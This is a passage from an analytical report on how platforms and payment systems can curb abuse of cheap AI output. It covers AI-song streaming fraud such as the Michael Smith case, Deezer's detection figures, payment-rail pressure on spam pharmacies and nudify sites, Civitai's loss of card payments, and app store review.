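The fraudster spends $100 and collects $1,178. The other artists lose $1,108 in total, although their listeners play them as often as before. An artist with 10,000 plays receives about $59 instead of $70.

The service keeps $30 more than it would have without the fraud, because the fake listeners pay for their subscriptions. It therefore has less reason to act than a shop that has to refund angry customers. Its reasons are indirect. One is pressure from record companies, and another is that fake plays distort its recommendations, as McEvoy (2025) points out in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*.

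Most of the profit would disappear if the service split each subscriber's $7 only among the artists that subscriber played. The ten accounts could then recover at most $70 of the $100 they cost. The change would also shift money from honest artists whose fans play music all day to those whose fans play little. It would not stop a fraudster who used stolen accounts, because someone else would be paying for them.

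### Michael Smith's accounts

Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, ran his scheme from 2017 to 2024. The indictment's details are allegations, but many come from his own emails, and he later pleaded guilty to the conspiracy.

Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people in the United States and abroad to use them to open streaming accounts. He favoured family plans, which cost less per person. To make the accounts look unrelated, he paid for them with debit cards in false names and hid that they all operated from his home. Software on rented cloud computers then played his songs continuously. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts.

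On 20 October 2017, Smith emailed himself an estimate of what the scheme could earn:

- 52 cloud accounts × 20 streaming accounts = 1,040 streaming accounts
- 1,040 accounts × 636 plays a day = 661,440 plays a day
- 661,440 plays × half a cent = $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year

By this estimate, each account earned about $95 a month, far more than a subscription costs. Each also played a new song about every two minutes and sixteen seconds, day and night. No person listens like that, so the accounts could be detected regardless of what they played.

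Smith wrote this email a year before he began playing AI-generated songs. At the time, he lacked enough music. He wrote to an associate in 2019, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down." If 1,040 accounts share 100 songs, each song gets about 6,600 plays a day, which looks odd for an unknown artist, but with 100,000 songs, each gets fewer than seven.

Smith first tried using a music publicist's catalogue, then offering other musicians fake plays for a fee or a share of their royalties. Neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, who agreed the following year to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month. The supplier told him that "this is not 'music,' it's 'instant music'". Smith gave the songs and their artists made-up names, such as "Zygotic Washstands" for a song and "Calm Knuckles" for an artist.

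Smith agreed to pay for the AI songs at $2,000 a month or 15% of their revenue, whichever was greater. In June 2019 he reported earning about $110,000 a month, 15% of which is $16,500, or between $1.65 and $16.50 per song. His case shows that the fraud was already profitable when songs cost a few dollars each, because a fraudster could spread that cost over thousands of fake plays. It doesn't show what happens once generation costs almost nothing, since generators that anyone could use, such as Suno and Udio, arrived several years later.

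AI removed the limit on Smith's supply of songs, which had kept his fraud small. Taking down a suspicious song hardly affects a fraudster who receives thousands more each month, though it hurts one who has only a few dozen. By February 2024, Smith claimed more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents per play.

### Five years of warnings

A distributor first warned Smith in March 2018 that one of his songs fitted the usual pattern of streaming abuse. In October it told him that several services had reported him and that it planned to remove all his releases. By March 2019 he was working with another distributor, which passed on a similar finding from a streaming service. He denied each accusation. In March 2023 he assured a third distributor that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming.

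Detection worked, but a blocked supplier could easily find another distributor because the distributors either had no shared record of whom they had removed or did not act on one. A group of music companies including Spotify, SoundCloud and TuneCore formed the Music Fights Fraud Alliance in 2023 partly to share such information, according to McEvoy.

The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that collects some of the royalties owed to American songwriters, stopped paying Smith in March and April 2023. A payer of this kind can see patterns across many songs that nobody could see in a single one. Hundreds of thousands of tracks under invented artists' names led back to one songwriter, and his representatives had to explain how he could compose and record so quickly. They insisted that he had written everything himself.

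Even this did not end the scheme, because the collective controlled only one of the pools. The bots played his songs 80.9 million times on YouTube Music in April 2023 alone, about nine times the total for Taylor Swift's whole catalogue there that month, according to Stereogum's *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (2026). A service that ranked its payees by total plays, instead of checking songs one at a time, would very likely have noticed him.

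Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). He must also forfeit $8,091,843.64, less than the $10 million alleged in the indictment.

Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years in prison. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that Smith's lawyers argued the fraud had hardly affected other artists. For any one artist, that is roughly true. Eight million dollars over seven years is about $1.1 million a year, while McEvoy puts worldwide streaming revenue in 2024 at more than $20 billion. If the loss fell evenly, an artist earning $50,000 a year from streaming would have lost about $3 a year. Such small individual losses are a reason for control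 at the payout. An artist who loses $3 won't notice, let alone sue, so somebody who can see the whole royalty pool has to look for the fraud.

### What Deezer has counted

Deezer, a French streaming service, introduced a detector for fully AI-generated songs in January 2025. It found about 10,000 a day at first, 30,000 in September and 50,000 in November, according to Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026). The table shows months for which Deezer's share of uploads is also available. The last column is calculated from the other two.

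| Month | AI songs uploaded per day | Share of all uploads | Other songs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% | about 90,000 |
| April 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at peak | under 90,000 |

Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported that Deezer's figure was still nearly 90,000 a day in October. The large influx of AI songs has therefore added to a fairly steady number of other songs, much as AI-written e-books have on Amazon. Part of the early growth could also be due to the detector getting better at recognising new generators.

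Listening to AI songs has not kept pace with their supply. They account for 1 to 3% of plays on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent in 2025. The figure for the whole catalogue was 8%, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*.

These figures give a rough estimate of AI songs' share of streaming fraud. If AI songs receive 1% of plays and 85% of those are fake, the fake plays make up 0.85% of all plays, or about 11% of the 8% that are fraudulent. If AI songs receive 3% of plays, their share of the fraud is about 32%. So AI songs accounted for roughly a tenth to a third of fraudulent plays at most, and songs that Deezer did not classify as fully AI-generated accounted for the rest.

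The dates don't match exactly, because the two fraud rates are for 2025, while Deezer gave the 1 to 3% range in January 2026 and repeated it in October. AI Musicpreneur's *Deezer detects 60000 AI tracks daily* puts the share of plays in September 2025 at only 0.5%, which would reduce the estimate to about 5% of the fraud. That share may have grown since, because uploads have. Deezer also counts only the fraud it detects.

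The 85% is a share of plays, not of songs, so it doesn't show that most AI songs are uploaded for fraud. A few people with bots could produce nearly all the plays while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears. Wendel nevertheless calls it evident that fraud is the primary purpose of uploading AI songs, and The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) says in its headline that "most of it is fraud".

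Deezer also has a commercial interest here. It began selling its detector to other companies in January 2026 (Deezer, 2026), and the product is worth more if the industry regards AI songs as a source of fraud. This is no reason to dismiss Deezer's unusually detailed counts, but other services have not published a comparable series to check them against.

Estimates for the whole industry are weaker. Morgan Hayduk, whose company Beatdapp sells fraud detection, told McEvoy that losses are at least a billion dollars a year. He started from Deezer's finding that 18% of uploads were AI-generated and valued each percentage point of market share at a couple of hundred million dollars. But share of uploads isn't market share, and songs that nobody plays earn no royalties. Applying Deezer's 8% fraud rate to the same value per point gives about $1.6 billion. That is the amount at risk if services paid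 for every fake play, and most of it would come from songs that Deezer does not tag as AI.

### Judging the song

Before they act, streaming services can ask whether AI made a song and, separately, whether a person played it. After the licensing collective accused Smith of faking plays, one of his representatives confused the two questions by assuring it that his works were "human-authored", which was false and would not have made the plays real.

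Deezer has labelled AI songs since June 2025. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) found that 80% of 9,000 people in eight countries wanted labels on AI music. Listeners also seem to underestimate how much AI music they have. Among streaming users in the survey, 74% thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but 57% of the people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 brought at least one such song with them. These are different groups, so the gap is only suggestive.

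Labels on AI songs inform listeners but don't affect bots. Deezer has promised a switch for the end of 2026 that will let users hide AI songs from search results, but it won't affect bots either.

Deezer also leaves AI songs out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and had excluded more than 42 million of them by August 2026. This limits how many people hear AI music and prevents bots from pushing an AI song into other people's recommendations. It doesn't stop bots from playing the song directly, which is how Smith made his money. It also applies to musicians who use generators honestly and have real fans.

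The harm to honest musicians depends on the detector's error rate. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the roughly 90,000 other songs that arrive each day, about 90 songs a day would lose their recommendations, or almost 33,000 a year.

Deezer's newest measure, announced in July 2026, is to remove AI songs used for fraud and those that nobody has played for six months (*AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). Removing unplayed songs tidies the catalogue but saves no royalties, because a song without plays earns none. A fraudster can also prevent a song's removal by having a bot play it once. Removing songs used for fraud is more relevant, but it penalizes fraudsters less now that songs are easier to replace.

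Bandcamp, where fans buy songs and albums directly from artists, went further in January 2026 and banned music made wholly or substantially with AI. It has no royalty pool for bots to drain, so the ban is a choice about what to sell, not a defence against streaming fraud. To enforce it, Bandcamp must judge each suspicious song and decide how much AI is too much.

Spotify allows AI music and has concentrated on spam and impersonation. In September 2025 it said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in twelve months and announced support for credits in which artists can say how they used AI. Like Amazon's disclosure rule for books, the credits depend on honest answers. The law firm Venable (2026) likewise sees the main danger in how an abundance of songs changes incentives when someone combines it with bots, impersonation or very short tracks, rather than in the abundance itself.

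### Judging the play

The evidence favours basing royalty payouts on whether a play is fraudulent rather than on whether the song is AI-generated. At least two-thirds of the fraudulent plays on Deezer appear to involve songs that it doesn't tag as AI, so even a perfect detector of AI music would miss most of the fraud. Smith, for example, ran his bots for a year without AI songs. At least 15% of the plays of AI songs on Deezer in 2025 were not detected as fraudulent, so refusing to pay for any plays of AI songs would withhold royalties that real listeners had generated.

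Identifying AI songs can still help a service decide where to look for fraud. By the 2025 figures, a play of an AI song was up to ten times as likely to be fraudulent as the average play. Some of that difference may be because Deezer examines plays of AI songs more closely.

Deezer's payment rule follows this approach by excluding manipulated plays from royalties, whatever song they involve. Wendel says any decision to stop paying for songs just because they are AI-generated would need careful consideration. Deezer's later, more specific statement contradicts a Music In Africa report that the company already excludes all detected AI songs from royalties.

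Withholding royalties cuts off the fraudster's revenue, which cheap songs can't replace. Smith moved about $1.3 million of his proceeds into debit cards between 2020 and 2023, largely to pay for his accounts. A fraudster who pays for subscriptions but receives no royalties loses money every month, however many songs he has. CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud* explains that the fraud is profitable until someone notices it, because royalties can exceed the cost of the subscriptions.

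The bots are hard to recognise. Smith sent his accounts through different networks and told his associates to make them undetectable. According to McEvoy, businesses now sell fake plays openly, and some advertise AI that invents listeners' identities in bulk and gets past the services' checks. A bot that plays 30 songs a day, pauses at night and mixes in famous artists looks much more like a person than one that plays 636 a day. It also earns far less, which limits the damage even if the service never identifies it.

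Deezer forces this choice on fraudsters by paying royalties at a much lower rate after a user's first 1,000 plays. One of Smith's accounts would have reached that limit on its second day. If the count restarts each month and, for simplicity, plays above the limit earn nothing, an account could earn $5 a month at half a cent per play, instead of $95. Smith would then have needed almost 20,000 accounts, instead of 1,040, to make the $99,216 a month he projected in 2017.

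Each of those accounts would lose $5 a month with a $10 individual subscription, but would make $2 if a family plan brought the price down to $3 per person. The limit therefore works best alongside checks that the members of a family plan are real people who live together. Smith told one helper to make up the names and addresses.

The rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether a listener is a bot, so no one is accused of fraud. But it also reduces payouts to the artists that keen listeners play most, because each of a listener's plays beyond a thousand a month earns less. A thousand plays a month is about 33 a day, or roughly two hours of music.

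Minimum-play thresholds are less well suited to the problem. Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on songs with at least 1,000 plays in the previous twelve months, so giving each of a million songs a handful of plays earns nothing. But Smith's 661,440 plays a day add up to 241 million a year, enough for about 241,000 songs to reach the threshold. McEvoy describes fraudsters who already play each song a few thousand times. An honest hobbyist with 900 real plays, at half a cent each, loses $4.50. The loss is small for one person, but the rule affects every small artist and only the least careful fraudsters.

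### Penalties on distributors, and artists who did not buy the plays

Smith needed a distributor to upload songs to the services, and distributors are in a good position to check who a customer is and how many songs that customer supplies. But they also earn money from the customers they keep. Spotify and Apple Music have tried to change that incentive by financially penalizing suppliers whose music attracts manipulated plays. Since 2024, Spotify has charged labels and distributors for each song with flagrant artificial streaming.

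A penalty gives a distributor a reason to investigate a customer but a stronger reason to drop one, because removing an artist who brings in a few dollars a year costs less than investigating. Kraakman warned about this burden on innocent third parties, and independent musicians have complained that their songs were removed over plays they say they never bought.

Artificial plays can come from several sources. An artist may hire a promoter who promises real listeners but uses bots, since companies that sell fake plays present them as a normal way to build an audience. A stranger may add a song to a playlist that bots play. Fraudsters can also have their accounts play other people's music so that the accounts look human. A distributor that receives only a notice that a song had artificial plays cannot see any of this.

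Smith's letters show why appeals are hard to judge. In 2019 he wrote that he had worked with promotion companies that claimed to be legitimate, that the service had given him no proof and no chance to defend himself, and that it was withholding money it owed him. An innocent musician could have written the same things, and a fraudster loses nothing by denying the accusation. Services have reason to keep their evidence private, because disclosing it would teach fraudsters what to avoid, and the licensing collective refused to give Smith's representative any documentation. Without seeing the evidence, an honest artist can't answer the accusation.

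The penalty affects how much such mistakes harm artists. If a service refuses to pay for 5,000 fake plays and leaves the song online, an innocent artist loses only royalties that no listener generated. If the service wrongly counts 5,000 real plays as fake, the artist loses about $25, at half a cent per play. If a distributor removes the artist's whole catalogue, the artist loses all future royalties from it, places on playlists and the play counts that concert promoters look at. Removal makes more sense when the evidence implicates the payee, as it did when one man's songs were played more than Taylor Swift's, than when it shows only a burst of plays on a single track.

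## Payment rails: what the spam studies showed and how far it applies to AI services

Michael Smith depended on streaming services to pay him, and they could withhold the money. A website that sells directly to customers doesn't depend on such a platform, only on the payment rails that carry their money.

Researchers have studied this control point most closely in spam, where pharmacies like the one that the Storm botnet advertised depended on card payments.

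### The parties to a card payment

Suppose a customer buys $100 of pills from an online pharmacy with a Visa card. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe roughly these steps:

1. The customer types the card number into the pharmacy's payment page.
2. The pharmacy sends the number and the amount to its own bank, usually through a payment processor, which handles the technical side.
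3. The merchant's bank passes the request over Visa's network to the customer's bank, which issued the card.
4. The customer's bank approves or declines. It can see the amount, the merchant's bank and country, and a four-digit code for the type of business, such as 5912 for a pharmacy.
5. About a day later, the customer's bank transfers the money to the merchant's bank, which credits the pharmacy after taking its fees.

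Nobody in this chain sees the pills, but the merchant's bank has a reason to care about them because customers can dispute a charge months later. If the seller has disappeared by then, the bank has to cover the refund. Banks therefore charge risky sellers 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop, and commonly hold back 10% of their revenue for 90 to 180 days. At 180 days, a pharmacy that takes in $500,000 a month would have about $300,000 held by its bank, and it could lose all of that if someone accused it of a crime. The holdback gives the bank the same kind of power that Amazon gets from paying royalties two months late.

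### Thirteen banks behind a billion links

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) investigated which of the services behind a spam business was hardest to replace. Between August and October 2010, the researchers collected almost 969 million web addresses from spam. Their software visited the sites and picked out those selling medicines, replica luxury goods or pirated software.

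These sites used 69,002 domain names but belonged to 45 affiliate programmes. An affiliate programme is a business that runs the shops, collects the payments and arranges delivery, while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission.

The researchers then tried to place 120 orders with prepaid Visa cards. The card issuer gave them the payment records, which identified each merchant's bank. Only 13 banks handled the 76 orders that received authorisation. Three of the banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods.

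That figure measures advertising rather than sales, so a programme that sent a lot of spam and sold little still counts heavily. It also assumes that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, which the test purchases confirmed with two exceptions. The study left out pornography and gambling, two other large categories of spam.

### Why a bank was harder to replace than a website

Other services were concentrated too. One Russian registrar, a company that sells domain names, had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains. The table compares the three services, using prices from Levchenko and colleagues and replacement times from both studies.

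| Service | Share of the largest provider | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | almost 40% | minutes, and under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | just over 10% | available on demand, from about $30 a month |
| Bank account for card payments | over 60% | at least five days and often weeks, plus fees and any revenue held back |

A pharmacy that lost its domain could be selling again the same morning. If a pharmacy with $500,000 in monthly sales lost its bank account, it would lose about $83,000 in sales over five days without card payments, and the old bank might keep the $300,000 it was holding. Few of the world's thousands of banks would knowingly take such a client. Levchenko and colleagues continued to place orders for another four months, during which many programmes changed banks, but the researchers found only one bank they hadn't seen before.

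The spam researchers doubted that complaints to the merchants' banks would work quickly enough, and some of the sales might not be illegal in the countries where those banks operated. They suggested instead that American banks refuse certain kinds of online payment from their customers to banks on a list. One test purchase would be enough to add a bank to the list, while a seller needs much longer to find a new one. American card issuers had already blocked some gambling payments in a similar way. However, an honest pharmacy with an account at a listed bank would also lose its American customers.

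### What happened after complaints

Companies whose brands were copied did end up complaining to the card networks, and this worked better than expected. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high risk and raised the fines for banks that served illegal sellers. Brand owners could place a test order and report the sale to the card network, which traced the merchant's bank and told it to act. A large software manufacturer began doing this systematically in November 2011.

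McCoy and colleagues were already placing their own test orders. Over two years they completed 429 of 676 attempted orders from 25 pharmacy and 15 software programmes. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. In nearly every case, the merchant account named in the complaint disappeared within 30 days.

Merchant accounts go out of use for other reasons too, so the researchers looked at what happened to the next purchase from the same programme after an account went out of use. The percentages below come from their counts.

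| After the account disappeared | All, no complaint (185) | All, complaint (48) | Pharmacies, no complaint (141) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next sale through the same bank | 36% | 10% | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Next sale through a new bank | 45% | 69% | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful sale | 18% | 21% | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

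The first row shows the clearest difference. Over a third of the accounts that drew no complaint were replaced by another account at the same bank, compared with only a tenth of those that drew one. A forced move is expensive, and McCoy and colleagues report that many programmes probably lost more than $1 million in withheld revenue.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The overall rise from 18% to 21% comes entirely from software. For pharmacies, the share with no further sale was lower after a complaint than without one. The software figure of 38% is six of 16 accounts, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

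The software sellers' messages to each other are better evidence that they were in trouble. In late November 2011, one programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member later wrote, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed" ("OEM" was the trade's name for pirated software).

McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference between the two trades mainly to the persistence of the complaints. The software manufacturer pursued all the programmes and complained about each new account as soon as it appeared, so even a bank that specialised in risky clients had little to gain from accepting a programme. The pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable, and the complaints against it were less consistent.

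This evidence is correlational. The brand owners chose which sellers to complain about and may have chosen the ones easiest to catch. Visa's new rules affected every seller at about the same time, and a Latvian bank used by several software programmes collapsed in an unrelated scandal in November 2011, just as the software campaign began. "No further successful sale" means that the researchers could not buy anything, but some sellers may have recognised them as investigators and gone on serving everyone else.

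### How sellers adapted

Pharmacies began to screen new customers, some by telephoning them and others by asking for identity documents or a prescription. This made test purchases harder, but it also drove away real buyers. After one programme began requiring photo identification, a spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Other sellers replaced branded products with generic ones, or dropped the complaining company's products, so that it no longer had grounds to complain.

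Sellers also used false business codes to keep the customer's bank from seeing what kind of purchase it was approving. In 2010 about 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct code, but by the middle of 2012 about 70% carried a false one, such as the code for a grocery store. A false code is a serious breach of the card networks' rules, so an account that depends on one is easier to lose than a correctly coded account at a tolerant bank.

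A few sellers tried to operate without cards. At one large pharmacy, cards had brought in over 95% of revenue, and customers did not follow when programmes switched to other payment methods. McCoy and colleagues say that attempts to sell pirated software through PayPal and Bitcoin had by all accounts failed. Whether payment controls work as well against AI services depends heavily on whether sellers still need cards, since paying with cryptocurrency is far easier now than it was in 2012.

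### Nudify websites

Nudify websites use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by ISD, a research organisation that monitors online abuse, found 181 of these sites, which together receive about 40 million visitors a month. Most give away a few images, then charge $0.10 to $1 for each additional image or $10 to $20 a month for a subscription.

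The business resembles the spam pharmacies in several ways. Many of the sites share an owner, and they pay commissions to outsiders who bring in customers. One site claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions, at rates of up to 40%. If that is true, these promoters alone brought it at least $6.5 million in sales.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an estimate of about $36 million for the whole trade, though accounts differ over whether that is a minimum or a maximum. Even if every dollar went through cards at a 10% fee, payment companies would earn only $3.6 million, a tiny amount for their industry, so they have little financial reason to protect these customers.

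Hosting is concentrated here as well. Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (2025), found that Amazon and Cloudflare served 62 of the 85 sites he examined. Cloudflare served 104 of the 181 sites in the ISD study. That study suggests that a few infrastructure companies could disrupt much of the trade, but warns that the sites could quickly move elsewhere, which is the same weakness the spam researchers found in hosting.

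One exception is MrDeepFakes, a fake pornography sharing site with more than 650,000 users, which closed in May 2025 after a service provider dropped it and it lost its data. An archive and a community are much harder to rebuild than a web page that takes in one picture and returns another.

It is difficult to tell how many nudify sites can still take cards. An automated scan by ISD found references to Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 25, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. But a site can display a company's logo without being able to take its payments, and the researchers did not check whether payments would go through. When they looked closely at 28 of the sites, they found card payments passing through intermediaries that convert the money into cryptocurrency. The customer sees a familiar card checkout, but the site may receive the money without needing an ordinary bank to accept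 it as a client.

A nudify site that is paid in cryptocurrency doesn't need the merchant account that made the spam sellers so vulnerable, so it has no held-back revenue to lose. The intermediaries still need access to the card networks, which could pressure them as Visa pressured the merchants' banks in 2011. But cutting off an intermediary that sells cryptocurrency to the general public would also hurt its many lawful customers, whereas a bank could drop a counterfeit software seller without affecting anyone else.

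Some sites have kept using ordinary payment services by disguising themselves. CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says* describes one of the most popular such sites, which sent customers' payments through fake shops that claimed to sell flowers or photography lessons. PayPal had banned the site a year earlier and closed the fake shops' accounts when it found them, but the site often opened new ones. This is the same trick as the false business codes of 2012, except that a PayPal account is easier to replace than a relationship with a bank.

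At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging service can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple and Google ban nudify apps from their stores, but they handle money that pays for the same service.

Payment pressure has not visibly reduced traffic to nonconsensual nude generators. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ten of the leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months before. But some visitors only use the free images, so sales could have fallen while traffic rose. Regular test purchases, like those in the spam studies, would show whether sales fell.

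Nudify sites have also not faced a campaign like the software manufacturer's. The manufacturer could recognise its own product on sale, had a legal claim, and could afford to pursue every new account for months. A woman who discovers a fake nude of herself usually can't tell which site made it and has no way to find out which bank handled the payment.

Payment companies can address only the commercial part of the problem, because people also make these images for free on their own computers.

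### What Civitai did without card payments

Civitai is a large website where people share AI image models and pay to generate pictures with them. Much of what they make is lawful, including a lot of pornography of invented characters. The news site 404 Media has repeatedly documented people using Civitai to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

Civitai (2025) says that payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. The company tried to satisfy them with narrower rules. 404 Media's *Civitai is banning AI generated incest and diapers* reports that Civitai prohibited several kinds of content, including nonsexual content such as pictures of guns pointed at people. Civitai also stopped creators from earning money on images of real people.

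Despite the concessions, Civitai announced that card payments would stop on 23 May, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. The processor left a day early, according to an update to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Civitai also banned models designed to imitate real people. It attributed the ban partly to the processors and partly to new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

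Without cards, the site turned to gift cards and cryptocurrency. The number of people buying its internal currency fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. These are the company's own figures, and the content bans may have driven some buyers away too, so they give only a rough idea of how much cards matter today. Losing cards hurt the site badly, but it still had almost half as many buyers, whereas the pirated software sellers of 2012 found hardly any who would pay in other ways.

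In October 2025 Civitai opened a second site without sexual content, which takes card payments through Stripe, and continued to run the original site without card payments. *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026), an advertisement by its competitor Sogni, says that Civitai moved its full catalogue to a separate address in April 2026 and accepts only cryptocurrency there.

The processors had asked Civitai to end all sexual content. It did not, but it banned models of real people, the part that did the most harm to others. ISD cites research that counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models of real people, most of them on sites like Civitai, so a ban at a leading site matters, even though it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

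The threat of losing card processing probably influenced Civitai more than the loss itself. While the processors still served Civitai, it kept changing its rules to satisfy them. Stripe can influence what appears on the new site but not on the old one, which takes only cryptocurrency and no longer depends on a card processor.

Other services gave in to pressure before payment processors cut them off. Tensor.Art, a similar site, "temporarily" restricted both pornography and images of real celebrities in July 2025, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

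The people who make the models have other sources of income. *Monet* (2026) studied 5,405 image models tailored for harmful uses and found 1,393 links to outside websites in their descriptions. About 600 of the links (43%) led to platforms where fans pay for access or membership. Many such platforms depend on card payments themselves, but unlike card networks they can look at what a creator is selling, which makes them a more precise control point.

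### Lawful work: Steam and itch.io

The main objection to payment controls is overblocking. Processors demanded that Civitai remove lawful pornography along with abusive images, and similar pressure soon reached shops that had nothing to do with AI.

In July 2025 Valve, which runs the computer game store Steam, banned games that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many sexual games. Later that month itch.io, a store for independent games, hid all its adult works from search while it reviewed them. Both decisions followed a campaign by Collective Shout, an Australian group that had objected to a game about rape and incest and had written to the payment companies. That game had already left both stores in April.

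The blocking at itch.io went far beyond the original target and covered works by thousands of people who had broken no law, including free works that involved no card payment. The store made the free works visible again about a week later but had to look for another way to sell the rest.

It was also hard to find out who had made the decision. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had not contacted it directly, but that processors had cited Mastercard's rule against sales that could damage its brand. Both statements can be true, because the network writes a broad rule, the bank and the processor each interpret it cautiously, and the shop removes whatever they might object to. A game developer who wants to appeal has a contract only with the shop.

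A processor has a financial reason to be cautious about which shops it serves. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shop sells $10,000 of goods a year and the processor keeps 2%, or $200. If the shop has a 1% chance of bringing the processor a $25,000 fine, the expected loss is $250. The processor does better by dropping the shop, even though 99 out of 100 such shops would never cause trouble. Investigating the shop would also cost more than $200. Music distributors face the same incentive when a streaming service fines them for fake plays.

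Blocking lawful sales was less of a risk with counterfeit software, because the manufacturer knew which shops it had authorised and a test purchase could prove that a sale was illegal. A complaint about "adult content" doesn't prove that a sale is illegal, because most adult content is legal. Payment companies will block less lawful work if the target is narrower, and a ban on tools for undressing real people is much narrower than a ban on all sexual content.

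### What the law asks of payment companies

American copyright law puts little pressure on payment companies. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued Visa, Mastercard and several banks for continuing to process payments to websites after it told them the sites were selling stolen copies of its pictures. A federal appeals court ruled two to one for the payment companies. The majority accepted that card payments made infringement more profitable, but reasoned that the websites could copy and distribute the pictures without card payments. The dissenting judge thought payment was an essential part of selling stolen pictures.

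The US Supreme Court has since narrowed this kind of liability further in *Cox v. Sony* (2026). Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict in 2019 against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew to be sharing music illegally. The Court sided with Cox, holding that a company is not liable for its customers' infringement just because it knows about it. The company must have intended its service to be used for infringement, which means it either encouraged the infringement or designed the service for it. A payment processor that serves all kinds of shops is very unlikely to be liable under that test.

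The complaints that closed the software sellers' accounts therefore relied on Visa's own contracts, which allow it to fine a merchant's bank, and not on a threat to sue Visa. A card network can rewrite the rules in its contracts in months, as Visa did in 2011, but it can enforce them as strictly or loosely as it likes.

Consumer protection law is stricter with payment companies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against a processor that helps a seller deceive its customers. In June 2025 the payment company Paddle agreed to pay $5 million to settle FTC claims that it had processed payments for deceptive technical support schemes. This approach fits nudify websites less well, because their customers generally get the images they paid for and the people harmed are not customers.

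In August 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about fake intimate images (State Attorneys General, 2025). They came from 44 states and three territories, according to their national association (NAAG, 2025). They asked the companies to explain how they identify sellers of such images and of the tools that make them, and to commit to doing more. They wanted the companies to look for these sellers instead of waiting for reports. According to Payments Dive, three search engine companies received a similar letter.

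The letter set no deadline and did not accuse the companies of breaking any law. Its main argument was that payment companies had withdrawn from other sellers of harmful content and should apply the same principles here. It would be more useful if the attorneys general also placed test orders and reported each new account, as the software manufacturer did. They have the staff and public authority that an individual victim lacks.

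Federal policy was moving in the other direction. Two weeks before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on "fair banking". It told banking regulators to stop treating reputational damage as a reason for a bank to avoid a customer, and it opposed refusals of service for political or religious reasons, including political objections to a lawful business. The order gives a game shop an argument against a bank that finds its products distasteful. It helps a seller of illegal goods much less, and it doesn't prevent a bank from refusing a customer because of fraud or frequent disputed payments.

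Whether a nudify website counts as a lawful business therefore matters a lot, and this varies by country. In Britain, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to supply nudification tools, according to ISD. A payment company that refuses such a seller there only has to establish what the seller is selling, which it can do with a test purchase. It doesn't have to judge questions of taste or what customers will do with the images.

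## App stores: review before software reaches a phone

Anyone can launch a nudify website without asking permission, but an iPhone app normally needs Apple's approval first, and most Android users get their apps from Google Play. Apple and Google therefore control entry, ranking and payment.

### What Apple and Google control

A developer first has to open an account, which costs $99 a year at Apple and $25 once at Google. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts then review every app, and Apple scans each one for malware. Developers must give reviewers full access, keep the app's servers running during the review and explain any feature that isn't obvious. Apple forbids hidden features and "overtly sexual or pornographic material".

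Apple can reject an app, remove it later or expel its developer, who then loses every app on the account. It closed about 193,000 developer accounts in 2025, according to *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026). Both companies also rank search results, sell ads among them, and process in-app purchases, including subscriptions, keeping up to 30% of the payments.

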